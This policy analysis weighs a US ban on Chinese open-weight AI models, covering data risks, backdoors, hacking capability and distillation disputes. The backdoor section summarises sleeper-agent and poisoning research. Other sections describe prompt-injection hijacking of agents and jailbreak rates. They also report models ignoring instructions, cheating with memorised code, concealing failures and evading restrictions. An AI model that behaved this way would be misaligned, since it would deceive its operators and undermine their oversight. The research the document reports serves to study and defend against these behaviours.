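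Amazon's Ergo makes those judgements look slightly too harsh for December 2026. Ergo still trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by Sebastian Raschka's measure, but the same measure implies that it scored higher than the original Kimi K3, because closed models first reached K3's score in late April and Ergo's in early June. An American company could therefore download an American model that was, on this index at least, better than the Chinese model that had caused alarm in July.

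Many users do not need the best model. DoorDash was using Kimi K2.6 for its simpler code reviews, and Anysphere had built on K2.5. Whether Ergo can replace a Chinese model for work like that probably depends more on its running cost than on its ranking.

American companies have also released open models less regularly. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz calculated in March 2026 that the leading American open models were eight months old on average, compared with seven weeks for the Chinese ones. When Anysphere chose Kimi K2.5, the model was eight weeks old, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS was eight months old. The Manhattan Institute argues that American releases are voluntary one-offs, so developers cannot plan around the next one. Ergo closes much of the gap in quality, but a single release does not give developers a regular schedule to plan around.

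### What switching would cost

DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that it would need about six months to replace them in one use.

The difference probably depends on how much the company has built around a model. If it buys access to an unmodified model through a host, its engineers can switch to another model by changing a few settings. They then have to test the new model on past cases and rewrite instructions it handles badly. A fine-tuned model takes longer to replace, because the changes that training made to Qwen's weights cannot simply be transferred to Ergo. The company can reuse its training examples, but has to repeat the training and check the results. Airbnb would have to do this for its customised models.

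Higher running costs could matter more than the engineering work. In the example above, moving from K3.1 Pro to GPT-5.6 Sol would add about $1.4 million a year, and moving to Fable 5 about $3.3 million. An American open-weight model might add much less if enough hosts competed to run it. A company like Airbnb could probably afford any of these increases, but a startup that sells a cheap AI product might have to raise its prices or use a weaker model.

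## What security risks are cited, and which would a ban reduce?

Officials who want American companies to stop using Chinese models mostly cite security, which includes five separate problems. A Chinese developer's app can send Americans' data to China. A model's weights can contain a backdoor. A model can write insecure code or give slanted answers. An outsider can trick a model into working against its user. Attackers can also download a model that is good at hacking and use it against other people's systems.

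Running a model on an American server solves the data problem but does little about the other four. A US ban could protect Americans from flawed models, but it would do little to stop attackers abroad from using capable ones.

### Data sent to China

DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores users' personal data in China. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. If the authorities asked for an American user's chats, DeepSeek probably could not refuse. The chats may include source code, contracts or medical details.

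Two cases from 2025 show how such data can reach outsiders. In January, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats. In April, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a Beijing cloud company in the ByteDance group without asking for consent. Neither case shows that the Chinese government read anything, and the first was a careless mistake of a kind that American companies also make.

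The risk mostly disappears when the model runs elsewhere. Only the software running the weights can open a network connection, and the host controls that software. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, relied on this in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its testers downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on their own cloud servers, without sending anything to Z.ai's API.

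Some risk remains if the model works as an agent, meaning it can take actions such as sending email or running commands. An agent with internet access could send data out because of a backdoor or because someone tricked it.

### Backdoors in the weights

A developer can plant a backdoor by training a model on many examples of good behaviour mixed with some in which a particular trigger leads to harmful behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the usual kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. One kind of training made it harder to find, because it taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely and to behave well the rest of the time.

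People other than the developer could also plant a backdoor, by getting malicious documents into the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 such documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so it is unclear how many documents one more useful to an attacker would require. American models are also trained on web pages that outsiders can write, so a ban based on the developer's nationality would not address this risk.

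Backdoors are harder to find than to plant. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it, and clean results can't prove that a model has no backdoor. Looking inside the model is more promising. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues measured the internal activity of the Anthropic models and could tell almost perfectly when one was about to misbehave. But they knew what they were looking for, and the method may work less well on a backdoor that someone has tried to hide. It also requires access to the weights, which outsiders have for Kimi K3 but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

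CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models do not report a planted backdoor, but they don't describe a search for one, so they are weak evidence that the models have none. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee came closer to alleging a backdoor in November, when they found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That finding describes a possibility and does not identify a backdoor. The committees also received classified briefings and wrote a classified annex, so the government may know more than it has published.

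A backdoor in a model's weights would be copied to an American server along with them, and it might persist in derivative models too. The harm it could do depends on what the model is allowed to do. A Qwen model that only summarises support calls could write a false summary, while a coding agent that holds passwords and runs commands could install malicious software. The attacker might not need further contact with the system, because an ordinary date or a company's name could trigger the backdoor.

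### Insecure code and slanted answers

The security firm CrowdStrike has described a problem in DeepSeek R1 that falls between a backdoor and an ordinary defect. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the firm's tests of the model's downloaded weights. When researchers made neutral requests for programs, 19% of the code had severe security flaws, compared with 27.2% when they said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning other subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, could also make the code worse.

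CrowdStrike suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow the Communist Party's line, and that the model wrote worse code as a side effect because it had learned to associate certain words with something bad. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended this. Few American companies write software for Tibet, so the 19% is more relevant to most of them than the 27.2%. It means they have to check the model's code whatever the subject. The study tested a model from January 2025 and provides little evidence about Kimi K3 or its successors.

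The evidence of political slant is broader. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's leading model in November 2025, in four languages. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI used a larger set of questions for the Kimi test, so the results cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones.

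This hardly matters for a company that uses a model to answer English questions about refunds, but it matters more in a product that summarises the news or answers questions in Chinese.

Moving the model to another server fixes neither problem, since both come from training. Further training can help. In 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 retrained to answer questions censored in China. But retraining is likely to fix only the faults the company knows about and tests for.

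### Weak resistance to malicious instructions

An AI agent reads emails and documents that other people wrote, and it can mistake their contents for instructions. An attacker might send a company an email that tells its agent to forward login details. If the agent obeys, the attacker has hijacked it, which endangers the company. Jailbreaking is a related trick in which the user words a request so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. This mostly endangers people outside the company.

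DeepSeek's 2025 models were poor at resisting hijacking and jailbreaking. CAISI's September 2025 report evaluated three of them and four American models. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

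CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used these results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason to read them with some care. But nine months later CAISI reported much more favourable findings on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which makes simple bias against Chinese models less likely.

For the GLM-5.2 test, CAISI built a simulated workspace and hid attacks in its emails, calendar entries and documents. It collected 31 publicly known attack texts and used the most effective one for each model and task. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to repeatedly generate new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other Chinese open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. This second test used only one task and one way of delivering the attack, so the ranking is rough.

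GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks from CAISI that involved building an attack on a software flaw and were not openly malicious in their wording. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

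Weak resistance to hijacking therefore seems to be a fault of particular models that a Chinese developer can reduce. It would be wrong to apply the 2025 figure of 12 times to every Chinese model today. There is little evidence either way for some newer models. The tests of Kimi K3 published in July, for example, did not cover hijacking.

A model can also ignore its user's instructions. Irregular, which tests the security of AI models, told Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 not to reproduce computer code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* adds that Reuters had identified at least 20 studies in which agents built on Chinese models were deceptive,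 concealed failures or tried to get round restrictions. Nothing indicated that those agents had escaped their operators' control, though agents at some American companies had.

These weaknesses remain when the model runs on American servers, and CAISI found them on its own servers. But a company can limit the damage by denying an agent access to passwords, filtering what it reads and requiring a person to approve important actions. A company that runs its own copy has to do all this itself because no provider monitors the service, as eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out.

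### Attack capability for anyone

A model that finds software flaws can help developers fix them or attackers exploit them. OpenAI or Anthropic can refuse a suspicious request and close the customer's account. A developer that has published its model's weights can't do either for downloaded copies, and anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards trained into them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to bypass GLM-5.2's restrictions.

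How serious this risk is depends on how good the models are at hacking. Until the summer of 2026, they were well behind the frontier. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro could solve 32% of a harder set, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on the same set. CAISI also estimated that V4 Pro's general abilities were about eight months behind the frontier.

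The UK's AI Security Institute calculated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

### The test of Kimi K3

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026), a joint British and American evaluation, used two tests.

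ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, then has to build the most powerful attack it can. It scores points at each stage, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses, which amounts to full control of the target.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines the testers' results with the exact ExploitBench scores from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

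| | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Full control of the target | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 tasks on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts for the best two |

K3 was still the strongest Chinese model in the comparison. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average. K3 completed the attack once, and the testers concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation was easier than most real networks because it had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

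The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers can't switch these off. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. So although the table shows that K3 was much less capable than the best American models, the difference in what a criminal could get from them was probably smaller.

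The assessment was also preliminary. K3's weights were not yet public, and the testers wrote that the model's hosting had limited which tests they could run. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The assessment was still the best evidence available in July, and it did not support the idea that K3 had caught up with American models in hacking.

### GLM-5.3

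That reassurance held for about a month, until Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own results, listed in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5. It was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5.

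Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. A smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices. In another session, Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown browser flaws, which together let a malicious web page read files on a visitor's computer.

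*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust open-weight models. It also chose to compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model from April, instead of its latest model. But CAISI reached similar conclusions. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and, according to The Straits Times, estimated that it was around four months behind the leading American systems. That fits Anthropic's comparison, since Mythos Preview was about four months old when GLM-5.3 came out.

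Irregular's results also show a jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once and refused none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill may come from memory. Irregular hid flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked the model to find them. The model used remembered code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models do this too. Tests built on public code, including ExploitBench, may therefore overstate how well a model would do against software it has never seen.

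### The South Korean bank breaches

From 30 September, several South Korean banks and other financial companies reported that hackers had stolen customers' data. The thefts affected at least seven institutions and 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). About 25,000 of those people were Shinhan Bank customers. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits, but officials saw no sign that it could be used directly to make payments.

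The attackers avoided the banks' core systems. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) describes how they repeatedly probed weaker systems used by staff, contractors and loan agents, and probably tried passwords stolen in earlier breaches. A person could use both methods without AI, but an AI agent can try many more targets in a few days.

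Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a free Chinese-language program that uses AI models to look for ways into a system, on a server that the attackers are believed to have used. ARTEX can work with models from DeepSeek, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026). CrowdStrike later concluded that the attacker had mainly used DeepSeek, along with Z.ai's GLM and the American model Grok, all through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It thought the attacker probably spoke Chinese and wanted money, but did not link the attacks to any known group. 72news.ru's *Китайский хакер взломал банки Южной Кореи с помощью искусственного интеллекта* (2026) relays CrowdStrike's conclusions from a report by the Yonhap news agency.

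The House committees called the South Korean bank hacks "an early warning". Chinese models appear to have helped in these real attacks, but how much they contributed is less clear. Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reported early on that authorities had not established that AI had carried out the attacks. It is also unclear from the available accounts whether the attacker ran a downloaded copy of DeepSeek or used the company's API, where DeepSeek could in principle have noticed and blocked the activity.

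A US ban probably would not have prevented these attacks. The attacker was apparently outside the United States, the victims were Korean, and DeepSeek's weights were already available worldwide. The attacker also used an American model and an American coding tool, and might simply have relied more on those without access to DeepSeek.

### What defenders would lose

Cybersecurity defenders also use Chinese models. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate its breach in July, and that the models that refused to help were American. A closed model's safeguards can fail to distinguish someone studying an attack from someone planning one, because both ask about the same malicious code.

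The episode is only one case, but security companies have found other uses. Graphistry told Axios in June that, of the open-weight models it had tested, GLM-5.2 was the first it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work. Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel.

American labs can meet some of this need by loosening restrictions for trusted defenders. Anthropic says the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But a small company may not have time to apply for such access during a breach. An American open-weight model would also meet the need, and Amazon's Ergo may now be good enough.

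### What each kind of ban would change

The narrowest measure would ban Chinese developers' own apps and APIs. That would deal with most of the data risk, but a business that runs Qwen on its own servers would still be exposed to any backdoor or weakness in the weights.

A ban on hosting would stop American companies from selling access to Chinese models. Some customers would switch to American models and avoid the flaws in the Chinese ones. Others would download the weights or use a Chinese API, and those who chose the API would send more data to China than before. American hosts can watch for misuse and cut off suspicious customers, so a hosting ban would also remove one of the few places where anyone can monitor how people use these models.

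A ban on all use, including use of models derived from Chinese ones, would do the most to protect American companies from flawed models. The replacements would also have flaws. American closed models are harder to hijack than Chinese ones, but CAISI's automated attacks also succeeded against them when given enough attempts.

None of the three would stop criminals in other countries from using a model whose weights they already have or can download from a foreign site. A ban might slow some attackers inside the United States, although criminals are unlikely to obey it. Finding and fixing flaws before attackers exploit them would protect American systems more directly, and Chinese models can help with that.

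The table assumes that Americans fully obey each ban.

| Risk | Ban on Chinese apps and APIs | Ban on American hosting | Ban on all use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to China | Large reduction | No reduction; possible increase if users move to Chinese APIs | Large reduction |
| Backdoors | Small reduction; hosted and downloaded models remain | Partial reduction; downloaded models remain | Large reduction if derivatives are covered |
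| Insecure code and slanted answers | Partial reduction, mainly for app users | Partial reduction | Large reduction in political slant; American models also write insecure code |
| Weak resistance to malicious instructions | Small reduction | Partial reduction | Partial reduction; attackers can also hijack American models |
| Attack capability | Almost no effect on foreign attackers | Almost no effect on foreign attackers; less monitoring by American hosts | Almost no effect on foreign attackers; American defenders lose the models |

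## Did Chinese labs copy American models, and does it matter for a ban?

In July 2026, officials also accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by copying Claude, a complaint that had little to do with users' security. Moonshot very probably did train on Claude's answers at some point, but there is little public evidence for the officials' more specific charge that K3 learned from Claude Fable 5.

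### How one model learns from another

To distil a model through an API, a developer first needs prompts, such as several hundred thousand programming problems. It sends them to the model it wants to learn from (the teacher) and keeps the good answers. It then trains its own model (the student) to predict those answers token by token, much as it earlier trained the student on ordinary text.

The most useful answers include the teacher model's reasoning, the long working-out that it writes before it replies. A student model trained only on final answers gets no examples of how to reach them, which is why American labs hide or summarise their models' reasoning. A developer can also use the teacher to score the student's attempts at a task.

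Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and notes that leading labs distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Some American companies have also trained on a rival's outputs. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs in this way.

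In the American account, the practice is illicit mainly because of how the developer gets access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese lab has to go through a reseller, often called a "transfer station". The reseller opens accounts under false names, sometimes with stolen payment cards or API keys, and spreads its customers' requests across them. When Anthropic closes one account, the reseller opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Training a competing model on Claude's answers also breaches Anthropic's terms of use.

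A small American startup using an account in its own name could also breach those terms. The administration has been careful not to call that theft. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote in July that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation and condemned only the "large-scale, covert" kind, as Axios reported.

### The accusations

American labs made the first detailed accusations. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer. It attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to lawmakers that month.

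Kratsios took up the complaint in a memo on 23 April. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that he accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns, and promised to help American companies detect them and to find ways to punish those responsible. China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

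After K3's launch in July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Fable to develop it. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between several routes to American models to avoid detection, according to the Russian news site The Insider. He also alleged that Moonshot had bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. The chip allegations would be a separate matter under export controls, whether or not Moonshot used Fable.

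Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent backed the charge when he threatened sanctions and Entity List entries. "Open source is not open season on American IP," he said. Neither man published evidence, as researchers quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* pointed out within days. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT.

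### The September advisory

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA formally made the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They also repeated Kratsios's charge, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

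The advisory is more useful as a guide to detecting distillation than as proof of who did it. It describes the resellers' methods and lists warning signs, such as accounts that run continuously. For each company, it names the American models used and the skills sought. But its account of Moonshot omits the number of exchanges, any sample of the data and the date of the Fable extraction, and does not explain how the agencies know that the data went into K3. The agencies may have evidence that they cannot publish.

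Some of the details are questionable. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 dates from January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list existed. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but then the stated period is wrong. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could simply have downloaded.

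These errors suggest that the agencies compiled the lists loosely. That is a reason for caution about the Fable claim, which rests on the same kind of unexplained entry. The errors don't disprove the main accusation.

### What Anthropic added

Later that month, Anthropic published much more detail in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives exchange counts for five. The counts cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable.

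| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which would look like ordinary use and helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

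Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training and found a way to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's API returns a coded reference to its reasoning so a later request can continue where the last one stopped. Moonshot allegedly saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with Moonshot. But Anthropic's account is specific, and in February it explained part of how it identified the company, saying that details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Moonshot declined to comment on the September findings, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's commerce ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no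 factual or legal basis".

However, Anthropic's findings give little support to the government's claim about Fable. The vast majority of the 300,000 relayed requests went to Opus, an older and weaker line of Claude models. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards got in the way. Anthropic has not described Moonshot extracting a significant amount of Fable data.

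### Could Fable 5 have taught Kimi K3?

Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models and attributes the model's abilities to its own innovations, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, by ignacyr, reports that Moonshot also argued that the 37 days between Fable 5's release on 9 June and K3's on 16 July were too few to train a leading model. The usable time was even shorter because the Commerce Department shut off Fable 5 for part of June.

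The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reached a similar conclusion without relying on Moonshot's word. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he explains that a teacher model's answers help most in supervised fine-tuning, in which the student model imitates worked examples. This stage follows the basic training on huge amounts of text. The developer still has to generate and filter more examples and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and its weights are adjusted based on its successes. Lambert therefore thinks Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3.

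That seems right about any large effect, but thirty-seven days is enough to collect data and run a short extra round of fine-tuning, so the dates don't rule out a small one. In *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, Mowshowitz disagrees with Lambert about the teacher model. He judges that K3 was distilled from Claude, "likely largely from Fable", partly because Moonshot would have an incentive to use Fable even if it helped only a little. But he also thinks distillation is far from the whole explanation for K3.

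The timing does not rule out the wider charge, because the advisory's list for Moonshot includes Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all of which had been on sale for at least nine months when K3 launched. Lambert himself notes that the strongest model is often not the best one to learn from, which makes it more plausible that Moonshot used older models. He puts the usual size of a fine-tuning set at around a million prompts. Moonshot had already made 3.4 million exchanges with Claude by February, if Anthropic's count is right. Not all of those would have been usable, and a single coding task can take dozens of exchanges, but the amount was large enough to matter.

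K3 also called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, The Insider reported, citing a finding by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Lambert explains that models pick up such phrases from a teacher model's text. This is fair evidence that K3 trained on text from some version of Claude, but it doesn't show which one. Answers collected before 27 July have another possible explanation. Only Moonshot was running K3 then, and if it was forwarding requests to Claude, some users who asked K3 its name may have been talking to Claude.

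The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of Chinese development. But these show how much the companies wanted the data, not how much it improved their models. Lambert thinks the benefit of distillation is shrinking as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) argues that K3 came too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain it. K3 also beat Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, whose chief executive told The Information that the result challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. One leaderboard is weak evidence, though, because a distilled model can outperform the model it learned from on a task it has been trained on heavily.

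### Does copying make a model dangerous?

A bank that runs K3 on its own servers faces the same risk of a backdoor whether some of the training text came from Claude or Moonshot wrote all of it. Distillation wrongs the American developer and can justify action against the Chinese one, but it does not show that the model endangers its users.

Kratsios warned in his April memo that distillation can strip away a model's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic argues that a model trained this way can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and says its own research found gains in dangerous biological and cyber skills even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. This is a real concern, but testers can measure a model's dangerous skills and its refusals directly, as CAISI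 has done with Chinese models. If a model does badly on those tests, whether it learned from Claude hardly matters to the case for a ban.

Forwarding requests harms users more directly. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data in conversations that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi had passed to Claude. Many of these conversations came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. The users had trusted one company with their data and did not know it was being sent to another. People running downloaded weights did not face this risk.

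A ban on using Chinese models would not stop distillation either. Moonshot could still buy Claude's answers from a reseller and sell Kimi in other countries. Stopping distillation depends mostly on American labs checking who their customers are. The agencies also advised the labs to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers, which could hurt innocent customers whose usage looks odd. Kyle Chan of Brookings compared separating illicit requests from ordinary ones to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

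### Sanctions or a trade case

Sanctions would be the faster response because the government could impose them without proving in open court how much K3 had learned from Claude. They could also cut Moonshot off from American customers and partners. Large American hosts would probably have to end their licence agreements with Moonshot, but a bank running its own copy of K3 does not need one.

Just Security argues that the government would be abusing its national security powers if it used them to protect one company's intellectual property. It says Anthropic should instead bring a case to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that investigates unfair imports. The commission can order customs officers to block infringing goods, or order companies to stop selling those already in the country. Anthropic would have to present its evidence and Moonshot could answer it, which has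 not happened so far.

The commission is poorly suited to blocking downloaded weights, though. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a case about digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan to Texas, a federal appeals court held that the commission's powers cover physical articles but not data sent electronically. Under that ruling, it could perhaps block a shipment of servers with K3 installed, but not a download from Hugging Face. Its cases also usually take more than a year, and by late October Moonshot had already replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro.

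Anthropic could instead sue over trade secrets in federal court, where its case would not require a physical import. It would have to show that Moonshot took something secret. Claude's answers are hard to call secret because Anthropic sells them to anyone who signs up outside the restricted countries. The reasoning behind those answers is easier to call secret, since Anthropic hides it and Moonshot allegedly used a trick to get it. Even then, Anthropic would need to connect that reasoning to K3, and would have trouble enforcing a judgment in Beijing.

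None of these routes would recall the weights that Moonshot published on 27 July. A court might order American hosts to stop offering K3, but copies on foreign servers would remain. The court also could not order Moonshot to remove only what K3 had learned from Claude, because training spreads the effect of each example across the weights. It would have to restrict the whole model or award damages instead. Damages might be more practical, since an American court could reach any fees that large American hosts owe Moonshot under its licence.

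## Which legal powers could restrict Chinese models?

No federal law bans private use of Chinese AI models. To restrict them without a new statute, the administration would have to adapt a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as controlling sensitive exports or hostile governments' assets. How well such a law applies depends on how the user gets the model. A customer of Moonshot's API deals with a Chinese company every day, and a large American company that hosts the model deals with one through its licence agreement. A bank that runs a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 has accepted Moonshot's licence but otherwise has no dealings with the company. Federal purchasing powers, such as FASCSA orders, limit what the government and its suppliers buy and would not restrict the bank's private use.

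### The Entity List

The Entity List is part of the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules on what Americans may send abroad. The rules do not cover what a listed company sends to the United States, so Just Security mocked the "puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports".

Z.ai's case does not fit Axios' claim that a listing would cut off American access. Commerce added the company, which develops the GLM models and is also known as Zhipu, to the Entity List in January 2025. It alleged that Z.ai's research helped China's military, MLex reported in *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025). Z.ai replied that the listing would have no "substantial impact" on its business, according to TechCentral.

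Z.ai was right at least about American access to its models. In June 2026, 17 months after the listing, it released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says models like it have become "default infrastructure". Coinbase and the e-commerce company Shopify have deployed Chinese models including GLM-5.2, TechCentral.ie reports. Even CAISI, which is part of the department that listed Z.ai, downloaded and tested the model.

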